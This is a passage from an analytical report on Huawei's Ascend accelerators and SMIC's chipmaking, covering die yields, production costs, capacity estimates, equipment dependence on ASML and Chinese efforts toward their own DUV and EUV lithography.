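The model helps explain why Huawei used smaller dies in its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950. The chip has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C, so each package has about 40% less logic silicon. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC, but Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950.

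A wafer holds 78 of the larger dies, according to Morgan Stanley figures relayed by Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. By the usual geometric approximation, it holds about 143 of the smaller ones. With 0.26 defects per cm², one wafer gives:

- 78 × 18% ≈ 14 working dies of 665 mm², enough for 7 packages
- 143 × 35% ≈ 50 working dies of 400 mm², enough for 25 packages

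The area of working silicon slightly more than doubles, from about 9,200 to 20,200 mm² per wafer. The number of accelerators more than triples, and they are no weaker. Sources told Reuters in March 2026 that the 950PR has slightly more raw computing power than the 910C. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* similarly argues that combining smaller dies with advanced packaging would give Chinese designers in general reasonable yields and large volumes.

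Some packages also fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes an 80% packaging yield for earlier Ascend chips, which would reduce the 25 packages to 20. A failed package is expensive because it can waste good logic dies and scarce memory.

Real yields can be higher or lower than the model predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the model assumes. An accelerator also contains many copies of the same core, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the rest of the die. But Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, which requires finer patterning than the N+2 process behind the 70% assumption. The defect density on N+3 could well be higher.

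### The published estimates

The most optimistic reputable estimate of current yields dates from February 2025. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. The improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. But SMIC did not make all of those chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC supplied 2.9 million Ascend dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. TSMC's dies may therefore account for part of the profit.

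Morgan Stanley's 2025 yield estimate was lower, at 30% for the 910B die that year, with 70% expected by 2027. Zafar took these figures from a snippet of the bank's report on social media, and at least some of the numbers were garbled along the way. The article puts SMIC's 2025 revenue from these chips at 58.5 million yuan, which would pay for fewer than 1,200 of them at the price it gives.

Two estimates from December 2025 are lower still. Bloomberg reported a 20% yield for Cambricon's 590 and 690 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. The market research firm TrendForce separately estimated a yield of around 20% for N+3 and N+4 in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), attributing this to their heavy use of multi-patterning. It described N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process, and the usual choice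 for AI chips, including Huawei's.

| Period | Product or process | Yield | Origin | Defects per cm² on a 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Ascend | 20% | Financial Times | 0.24 |
| Early 2025 | Ascend | nearly 40% | Financial Times | 0.14 |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% | Morgan Stanley | 0.18 |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon 590 and 690 | 20% | Bloomberg | Die size unknown |
| Late 2025 | N+3 and N+4 | around 20% | TrendForce | Die size unknown |
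| 2027, forecast | Ascend 910B | 70% | Morgan Stanley | 0.05 |

Epoch AI assumes 0.26 defects per cm², slightly more than any of the estimates for Ascend dies, but this may still be too low for N+3. If TrendForce's 20% yield applied to the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies, the defect density would be 0.40 per cm², and a wafer would give 14 packages instead of 25. Both numbers remain possible, because TrendForce didn't tie its figure to a die size and disagrees with Epoch AI about which process Huawei's accelerators use.

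The evidence from 2026 is less specific, pointing to a persistent yield problem without giving figures. Dolphin Research's *SMIC* (2026) attributes the company's weaker gross margin in the last quarter of 2025 mainly to low yield on its 7 nm-class process. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to push its Dutch lithography machines beyond their intended capabilities for Huawei, often with low and inconsistent yields. TrendForce reports that SMIC's switch to Chinese tools and components is making its production lines less stable.

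Cost estimates are even weaker. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed a report from the technology site Wccftech that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and that their yield was one-third as high. Together these figures would make a working die cost up to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's (1.5 ÷ ⅓). Wccftech traces the 50% to an account on X called Jukanlosreve. The March 2025 report also said that Huawei planned to use the 5 nm process for the Ascend 910C, but the 910C in the teardown that Epoch AI cites had TSMC dies. Another account put SMIC's 5 nm yield at 60 to 70%, but Jukanlosreve, citing an undisclosed source in China, said that number was made up.

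The yield model roughly supports the rumored ratio of one-third for an accelerator with very large dies, but not for SMIC's products in general. With 0.26 defects per cm² at SMIC and 0.10 at TSMC, SMIC's yield would be 80% of TSMC's for a phone die, 53% at 400 mm² and 34% at 665 mm². If SMIC's wafers do cost 50% more, a working SMIC die would cost 1.9 times as much as TSMC's for the phone die, 2.8 times at 400 mm² and 4.4 times at 665 mm². Huawei would have avoided much of the rumored yield gap by moving to smaller dies.

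### Machine hours and production time

A die that fails uses as much machine time as one that works. So at a yield of 35%, each working die takes up nearly three dies' worth of time on every machine in the factory, and at 18% it takes up almost six.

Multi-patterning adds to this because a wafer goes through a lithography machine once for every mask. Suppose a process sends each wafer through the immersion machines 30 times, and a denser version needs 36 passes. The same machines can then finish only 83% as many wafers (30 ÷ 36). If the extra steps also reduce the yield from 35% to 30%, the output of working dies falls by 29%. Multi-patterning also requires more deposition and etching.

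SMIC has little spare capacity to absorb such losses. It used 93.7% of its company-wide capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

More steps also keep a wafer in the factory longer, which slows learning. Engineers often can't tell whether a change has reduced defects until they test the finished dies. If that takes four months, they can complete three rounds of correction in a year, but if it takes five, they can complete only two. For comparison, Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator that uses it.

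### Power

In phone-chip tests compiled by Ahmad and Wagner, the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 W. One of Apple's efficiency cores, which are small cores for light work, draws 1 W and is 20% faster at integer arithmetic, so it does about 5.4 times as much work per watt.

That ratio overstates the effect of SMIC's process because it compares a Huawei core running near its top speed, where power use climbs steeply, with an Apple core designed to save energy. The Firestorm core in Apple's M1, a 2020 processor, is a fairer comparison. It draws about the same power as Huawei's core, 4.5 W, and is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, and the rest of the difference comes from a clock speed about 16% higher (1.57 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.16).

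The work a core does per cycle depends mainly on its design, while the clock speed it can reach on a given power budget depends heavily on the manufacturing process. By that split, about two-thirds of Apple's lead comes from design, but the split is rough because the process also affects the design. TSMC made the M1 on N5, which is denser than N+3, and a denser process gives designers room for wider cores and larger caches. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the process and Huawei's core designs but don't quantify either. Separating the two effects would require comparing the same core made on N+3 and on a TSMC process, and no such pair is known.

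Part of the process penalty comes from voltage. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, and a better process can reach the same clock speed at a lower voltage. The Kirin 9030's fastest core needs 1.1 V to run at 2.75 GHz, according to Epoch AI. If a better process needed only 0.9 V at that speed, switching power would fall by about a third, because (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.67.

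SMIC's move from N+2 to N+3 has had mixed effects on energy efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030's smallest cores do 45% more integer work per unit of energy than their predecessors. The middle cores do 7% less, because their power use rose faster than their speed. Neither type could hold its rated maximum frequency in the tests, which suggests that heat, power or stability limits them.

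Accelerators run different workloads from phone processors, so these ratios don't carry over directly. A Huawei card with the Ascend 950PR draws 600 W, according to TrendForce. On paper, the chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.7 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100, rated at 700 W, performs 2.8 trillion per watt. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 performs nearly three times as many operations per watt as the 950PR, assuming the B300 draws its maximum rated power of 1,400 W. The true gap may be larger, because the Huawei card's memory bandwidth is an eighth below the chip's specification, and its arithmetic may also be slower than specified.

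For a single card, this inefficiency is a small expense. A card running at 600 W all year uses about 5,260 kWh, which comes to $420 at an assumed price of 8 US cents per kWh, or 3.5% of what a 950PR card cost in September 2026. Whole systems use considerably more power, because weaker chips need more networking equipment to provide a given amount of compute.

### SMIC's profits and the state's money

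SMIC made money in 2026 despite these costs. First-quarter net profit rose 5% to $197.4 million, while operating expenses rose 30% (TrendForce, *SMIC Q1 Net Profit Up 5%, Misses Forecasts*, 2026). Second-quarter profit rose 262% from a year earlier to $479 million (Zhang, *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*, 2026). Third-quarter profit rose 123.4%, on record revenue of $3.19 billion (Ma, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026).

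Profitable older lines were probably covering part of the cost of N+2 and N+3, so these profits don't prove that the two advanced processes pay for themselves. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter to AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which foundries generally make on older processes. An earlier price rise of about 10% also had more to do with memory demand and older processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%*. In Dolphin Research's view, low yield on the advanced process pulled the overall gross margin down to 19.2% in late 2025.

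SMIC's pricing power is growing. James reported that SMIC told customers in August 2026 to expect "fairer pricing", and Chinese AI chip designers can't easily switch to another manufacturer. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until at least mid-2028.

Revenue from customers doesn't fully cover SMIC's expansion. The company earned $685 million on revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025, The Standard reported. Its capital spending that year was $8.1 billion, nearly twelve times its profit, and it planned to spend about the same in 2026 while depreciation rose by about 30%, according to Dolphin Research. The same firm calculates that SMIC's gross margin, which was 21% in 2025, must reach about 27% before the company can fund investment of $7 billion to $8 billion a year from its own operations.

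The state has helped to fill the gap, largely as an investor. In 2020, two state-backed funds agreed to put $2.25 billion into the Shanghai subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced lines. In 2024, the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole industry. If an investor accepts low returns for strategic reasons, it is providing a subsidy even without a grant. SMIC doesn't separately report the public money behind N+2 and N+3, so outsiders can't calculate the subsidy per wafer or per accelerator.

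The government also supports the industry by pressing Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's products with domestic ones, and those companies bear the cost.

### Ascend prices and what a dollar buys

Those buyers paid more as 2026 went on. In September, Reuters reported that the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan per card at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for the new 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised prices. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese firms increasingly bought on the grey market at several times the price paid abroad.

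An earlier comparison with Nvidia no longer holds at the new prices. Epoch AI had assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which gave the B300 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The table repeats the calculation with the September prices, at the exchange rate Reuters used.

| Accelerator | Price | Billion 4-bit operations per second, per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar |
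|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 338 | 200 MB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 100 | 200 MB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,300 | 54 | 107 MB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, September 2026 | $11,900 | 168 | 134 MB/s |
| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $16,400 | – | 195 MB/s |

The B300 now offers 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and nearly twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar. The cheaper 950PR comes closer, with half the B300's arithmetic per dollar and two-thirds of its bandwidth per dollar. The old 910C still almost matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's real advantage is probably larger than these figures because its software is better. But under the export controls, few Chinese buyers can buy a B300 for $40,000.

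Buyers continue to order Huawei's chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). At the September price, the chips would cost about $6 billion.

### Does a high production cost matter?

One argument is that SMIC's costs are nearly irrelevant because accelerators sell for far more than their silicon costs to make. Morgan Stanley's figures support the premise. Chan and colleagues price the 433,000 wafers for the B300 at $21,945 each, or about $1,740 of logic wafers per accelerator, which is 4% of a $40,000 selling price. Even if the wafers cost 4.5 times as much, they would account for only about 20% of the price.

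Applying the same test to Huawei requires assuming a price for SMIC's wafers. Suppose SMIC charges about $32,900 per wafer, 50% more than TSMC charges for the B300's. If a wafer supplies enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s, the logic in each costs $1,300. At the lower yield of 20%, it costs $2,300. A 950PR sells for about $11,900, so the logic accounts for 11% to 19% of the price.

Huawei's price list supports the same conclusion. The 950PR and the 950DT use the same logic dies, yet the 950DT costs over 170,000 yuan more. SMIC's yield affects both cards equally, so faster memory, packaging and scarcity must explain the difference. On cost, then, the argument is largely right about logic dies. Huawei could bear the cost of yields that would alarm a foundry in a competitive market, and buyers would hardly notice if the dies became somewhat cheaper.

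It is much less convincing about output. If the yield of Ascend 950 dies rose from 35% to 70%, each wafer would supply 50 accelerators instead of 25. At the 950PR's price, the additional cards would sell for about $300,000, roughly nine times the assumed cost of the wafer. When a foundry's factories are full and its access to new machines is restricted, the chips lost to low yield are worth far more than the wasted silicon. But they are only worth that much if Huawei can find memory for them, which is easier for the 950PR than for the 950DT, whose HBM is scarce.

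## How fast can China add factories, and with whose machines?

A foundry with poor yield can still raise its output by starting more wafers if it can equip the lines. SMIC doesn't publish how many wafers it starts on N+2 and N+3. According to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as "advanced". Every public figure for its capacity is therefore an outside estimate, and the estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

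### How much capacity is there?

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) projected in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this projection conservative, and it excludes the factories Huawei is building for itself.

In February 2026, two people gave Nikkei Asia a much lower number. They said China as a whole produced fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and one of them mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats these as monthly figures. That must be right, since 20,000 wafers a year would supply only about six million phones.

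The same article quotes a note from the bank UBS, which expected "advanced" factories to expand by 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. The wording suggests that the 2025 figure is capacity added during the year, although Tom's Hardware treats it as existing capacity. UBS's "advanced" category seems to include 28 nm and 22 nm lines, which are far easier to build.

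| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | China's output of relatively advanced chips | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, early 2026 | "Advanced" factories, probably including 28 nm | Target of 150,000 to 160,000 by end of 2027 |

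Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between capacity and output. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early and might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of the key equipment might not form production lines in 2026. Any tools left idle would count in an estimate based on machine purchases but not in one based on finished wafers.

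Zhao also expected SMIC to add about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026, measured in 300 mm wafers and across all its processes. The increase of 15,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for the advanced lines would be a little over a third of that. But to raise national output from 20,000 to 100,000 in two years, SMIC would have to devote its entire expansion to advanced chips, or other companies would have to build much of the capacity.

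SMIC is also a small producer next to TSMC. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reports that TSMC would reach 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and nearly 100,000 at 2 nm by the end of 2026. SMIC's 60,000 would be about 21% of that total. Since N+3 has roughly half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P, SMIC's wafers would carry only about 11% as many transistors as TSMC's, before allowing for SMIC's lower yield. The comparison also leaves out TSMC's 5 nm and 7 nm lines, which SMIC's processes most resemble.

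TSMC is also expanding faster. It raised its 2026 capital spending to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% going to advanced processes. Its spending on advanced processes alone would be at least $42 billion, about five times what SMIC planned to spend in total.

### Huawei's factories and the spread to Hua Hong

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC by building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of those machines went to engineers who take them apart to copy them. SiCarrier, a toolmaker tied to Huawei, had raised $2.8 billion and was spending part of it on factories that Huawei employees would staff. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

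Five months later, Nikkei Asia described a much more modest effort, in which PengXinWei, a Huawei-linked company in southern China, was a base for research and pilot production. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aimed to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. A pilot line can develop a process and test new machines, but it produces few wafers. Huawei's factories look unlikely to supplement SMIC's output much in 2026, though they could be a source of growth later in the decade.

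Hua Hong is closer to production. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) reports that the group's foundry business, Huali, began developing a 7 nm process in 2025 at a Shanghai plant that makes 22 nm and 28 nm chips. Huawei collaborated on the process, and SiCarrier supported the work after testing its machines in Shenzhen. Huali planned to reach a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, which the United States blacklisted in 2023, cutting off its access to TSMC, was already using the line for prototypes.

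The government made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali, which should save Huali some of the years SMIC spent developing them. Ahmad and Wagner also argue that sanctions against SMIC alone become less effective once other factories have its knowledge. However, the license doesn't guarantee Huali the same yield, because yield depends on particular machines and settings. If Huali used different tools, it would have to repeat much of the tuning.

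Washington responded before Huali reached volume production. In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and other suppliers restricting shipments to two Hua Hong plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). One was the Shanghai plant with the 7 nm line, and the other was apparently still under construction. Huawei had planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. Hua Hong may find substitutes from Chinese or other foreign suppliers, but changing machines during process development usually causes delays.

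### Does SMIC have wafers to spare?

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC would not limit Ascend production, because Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month and memory would run out first. But ten months later, Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

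The numbers support the first claim for Huawei's accelerators. At the 18% yield calculated earlier, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 280,000 working 910C dies, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues write that the same number of wafers would yield "millions" of dies per month, which is impossible because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.56 million of the large 910C dies even if every one works. The Ascend 950 needs fewer wafers because its dies are smaller. If each wafer supplies 11 to 20 finished packages, making the 1.5 million Huawei accelerators that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would take between 6,000 and 11,000 wafers a month.

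Phones use a lot of the capacity even though their chips are small. A wafer holds about 460 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, and about 320 of them would work at a 70% yield. Making ten million phones a year therefore takes about 2,600 wafers a month. If Huawei sold 40 million such phones a year, its phones and accelerators together would need between 17,000 and 22,000 wafers a month. That would take up all of the output Nikkei Asia reported but only about a third of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026.

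If SMIC had 40,000 wafers a month left over, it could make between 5 and 10 million accelerators a year for other customers at the same yields. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million in 2026. Fifteen designers would hardly be competing for capacity if SMIC had that much to spare. Either its operating lines process well under 60,000 wafers a month, or most of the wafers go to other products and to other companies' chips with very low yields. Their competition is indirect evidence, but it makes the higher estimate hard to accept as a measure of usable capacity.

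Central and local governments help decide how much manufacturing capacity each chip designer receives, two people told Nikkei Asia. Huawei is first in line, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Huawei can therefore have enough wafers but too little memory, while a designer far down the list can't get its finished design made. More memory would help Huawei immediately, but it would also let Huawei use more wafers, leaving fewer for other designers.

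The government could free some of SMIC's capacity by reducing Huawei's phone production. Patel and colleagues point out that Xiaomi and Oppo can still have phone chips made at TSMC, so China doesn't need SMIC's wafers for phones in general. But Huawei would lose one of its most profitable and visible products, and at current yields small phone dies are better business for SMIC than large accelerator dies.

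### The forecast of 66% self-sufficiency

The longest-range forecast, from Goldman Sachs, is that China's self-sufficiency in advanced chips will reach 66% by 2035. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026), in the trade publication DIGITIMES, reported this figure. In a report published the same week, Goldman expects the gap between supply and demand for Chinese logic chips at 7 nm and below to narrow to 34% by 2035, according to Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026). The 66% appears to be 100% minus that gap, in which case "self-sufficiency" means domestic supply as a share of China's demand for such chips.

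Goldman puts demand in 2035 at 619,000 wafers a month, after growth of 17% a year from 2025. The implied starting point and supply are:

- demand in 2025 = 619,000 ÷ 1.17¹⁰ ≈ 129,000 wafers a month
- domestic supply in 2035 = 66% × 619,000 ≈ 409,000 wafers a month

Demand in 2025 was nearly three times SMIC's estimated capacity. That demand presumably includes phone chips and other products that Chinese companies still order from TSMC. To supply 409,000 wafers a month in 2035, China would have to expand capacity by about 24% a year from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. That is slower than the 33% annual growth that Patel and colleagues projected for SMIC, but China would have to sustain it for nine years. If the 2026 figure is really closer to 20,000, the required rate rises to about 40%.

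The forecast is also lower than the government's reported goals. Adding 500,000 wafers a month to a base of 100,000 would give 600,000 a month in 2030, while Goldman expects about two-thirds of that in 2035.

Even if China made 66% of the wafers it used, it could be making a smaller share of its computing power. If foreign wafers in 2035 held twice as many transistors as Chinese ones, as N3P wafers do now compared with N+3, the domestic share measured in transistors would be about 49%.

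A lack of money probably won't prevent the expansion, but getting the machines is harder. SMIC plans to spend roughly $8 billion in 2026 and add capacity for 40,000 wafers a month, or $200,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. At that average, which is too low for advanced lines, adding capacity for 500,000 wafers a month would cost $100 billion. Goldman forecasts that China's chip industry will invest $82 billion in 2030 alone, according to Eastmoney's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026).

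### Why one missing machine can stop a line

A wafer passes through hundreds of steps on many types of machine, and the line can run no faster than the scarcest type allows. A foundry with plenty of scanners but no suitable inspection tools cannot use the scanners, as SMIC's idle equipment illustrates. Goldman estimates that Chinese toolmakers had 26% of the domestic market by value in 2025 and will have 38% in 2028. These national averages are a poor guide to advanced production, because a foundry could buy 90% of a line's machines in China and still depend on imports for the rest.

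Foreign machines now also take longer to arrive. SMIC said in November 2026 that some equipment orders were taking more than 24 months (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A machine ordered then with that wait would arrive at the end of 2028 or later, and SMIC would still need months to install and qualify it for production. Much of SMIC's capacity in 2027 and 2028 therefore depends on orders it has already placed.

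The government has tried to give domestic toolmakers a guaranteed market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that authorities were requiring chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese. The government had not published the rule, and officials relaxed it for advanced lines, where Chinese machines were not always available. A company can meet such a quota and still import the machines that are hardest to replace. If lithography takes a quarter of the equipment budget and inspection a tenth, a factory could import all of its lithography and inspection machines and still spend 65% of the budget on Chinese equipment.

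### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching and deposition, steps that multi-patterning makes especially important to SMIC. James (2026) writes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that they now outsell the American company KLA in these two fields. But KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so Lam Research and Applied Materials would be more demanding benchmarks. A better sign of quality is that Samsung and SK Hynix, which can buy from anyone, were reportedly evaluating machines from the Chinese etching specialist AMEC for their factories in China (TechNode, August 2026).

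Chinese machines have not replaced imports at the most advanced level. American suppliers were still serving Hua Hong's 7 nm project when the Commerce Department intervened, and Nikkei Asia found that foreign tools generally still far outperformed Chinese ones. An etching machine has to cut the same trench, a few tens of nanometers wide, across the whole wafer and from the first wafer to the ten-thousandth.

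Toolmakers learn to do this by running their machines on a working production line, where a fault can ruin wafers that a customer has paid for, so foundries are reluctant to take the risk. One solution has been for Chinese companies to test new equipment and materials on a real line at JHICC, a former memory maker on the US blacklist.

Progress in inspection and measurement is slower. These machines search wafers for defects and check dimensions, film thickness and the alignment between layers. A foundry can keep producing chips with tools that miss the smallest defects, but its engineers will be slower to find out why dies fail. Multi-patterning also gives them more layers to check. Goldman sees Chinese suppliers moving beyond etching and deposition into inspection and into ion implantation, the step that adds impurities to silicon to control how it conducts. But *China's foundries have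 won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) still lists high-end measurement equipment, along with lithography, among the gaps holding China back.

| Type of machine | Position of Chinese suppliers in 2026 | Remaining dependence in advanced production |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Strong sales and the longest record | Foreign tools for the most demanding steps |
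| Inspection and measurement | Entering the market | High-end tools, especially KLA's |
| DUV lithography | First immersion scanners under test | Nearly all scanners come from ASML |
| EUV lithography | Prototype without working chips | No machines from any supplier |

### The stock of ASML scanners

SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips on ASML's immersion scanners, and it doesn't need the newest models. Patel and colleagues consider the NXT:1980 series fully capable of making 7 nm-class logic, and probably more advanced chips if someone subsidizes the low throughput and yield. ASML could still ship that series to China in 2025, including to certain SMIC sites. Chinese companies had also bought years' worth of equipment before expected restrictions took effect.

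A rough calculation shows how far such a stock might go. Suppose a scanner can expose 275 wafers an hour and achieves 60% of that over a 30-day month, after maintenance, repeated exposures and slower runs for difficult layers. If each wafer needs 36 immersion exposures, as in the earlier example:

275 × 24 × 30 × 0.60 ÷ 36 = 3,300 wafers a month per scanner

| Advanced capacity per month | Scanners needed | Years of production at five scanners a year |
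|---|---|---|
| 60,000 wafers | 18 | 4 |
| 100,000 wafers | 30 | 6 |
| 600,000 wafers | 182 | 36 |

The true numbers could easily be twice as high, because the number of exposures on N+3 isn't public and SMIC may run its scanners more slowly. They would still be small compared with the roughly 130 machines that, by James's figures, ASML sells in a year. China could probably reach 100,000 wafers a month with scanners it already has or has ordered, if it took some from lines that make older chips. Reaching 600,000 would require many more scanners.

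The existing scanners also need constant maintenance. Lasers and moving stages wear out, and engineers have to keep recalibrating the system that aligns each layer with the last. ASML supplies parts, software and specialists for this work, and export rules can restrict all three. If SMIC lost that support, its scanners would probably deteriorate gradually, spending more time out of service and drifting out of alignment. In the calculation above, a drop from 60% to 50% of full speed would cut capacity from 60,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, the equivalent of losing three of the 18 scanners. Poorer alignment would also lower the yield on the remaining wafers.

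### Chinese immersion scanners

China now has its own immersion scanners, though not yet for advanced chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that in July 2026 another Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered its first five systems and chip factories began validating them for 28 nm production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move toward limited commercial use.

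A 28 nm scanner could in principle help to make a 7 nm-class chip. An immersion machine with the same wavelength and optics as ASML's prints equally fine lines, and multi-patterning can produce features finer than a single exposure allows. The difficulty is alignment, because a 28 nm chip needs few layers that combine several exposures and so can tolerate errors that would ruin the wires on N+3. Success at 28 nm would show that the scanner prints properly and runs reliably, but not that it can place one pattern on another to within a nanometer or two, hour after hour.

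A Chinese 28 nm scanner can still be useful to the advanced lines. If Chinese machines take over work on older chips, foundries can move their ASML scanners to N+2 and N+3. They can also use Chinese scanners for the upper layers of an advanced chip, where the wires are much farther apart. Even before any Chinese scanner is good enough to replace the ASML machines, either approach would let foundries use their existing ones to make a larger number of advanced chips.

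James puts Chinese output at only five machines a year. Even if each matched an ASML scanner, five would support only about 16,500 more wafers a month in the example above. Optics may be limiting output. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts the Financial Times's finding that Huawei was funding lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their tools, but that the most important machine relied on lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. A supplier that has to find such lenses through other channels can build a few scanners but can't plan on building a hundred.

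### The EUV prototype

A working EUV machine would let SMIC avoid much of its multi-patterning. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government's target was to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

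Chinese companies spoke more openly about the effort in 2026. In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The prototype had not yet produced any chips when James reviewed the program in August, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was also cautious about the autumn's announcements.

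The most specific of these came from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, which showed a 15 W light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. That would mean 2029 to 2031 for the light source, which is only one part of a scanner.

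The power of the light source determines how long each exposure takes. When foundries began volume production with EUV in 2019, ASML's sources had reached about 250 W and its machines were rated at around 125 wafers an hour. A 15 W source delivers one-seventeenth as much light. If the rest of the machine were identical and its speed fell in proportion to the light, it would expose only seven or eight wafers an hour. That is enough for experiments, but a factory would need about seventeen such machines to match the output of one of ASML's early production models.

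Most of the light in an EUV machine never reaches the wafer. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors, which also absorb some of it. If the light meets eleven reflecting surfaces, including the mask, and each reflects 70%, about 2% arrives (0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02). If each reflects 65%, less than 1% arrives, so slightly less reflective mirrors can halve the machine's speed. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth to form a sharp image. ASML gets its mirrors from Zeiss, and China has to develop a replacement.

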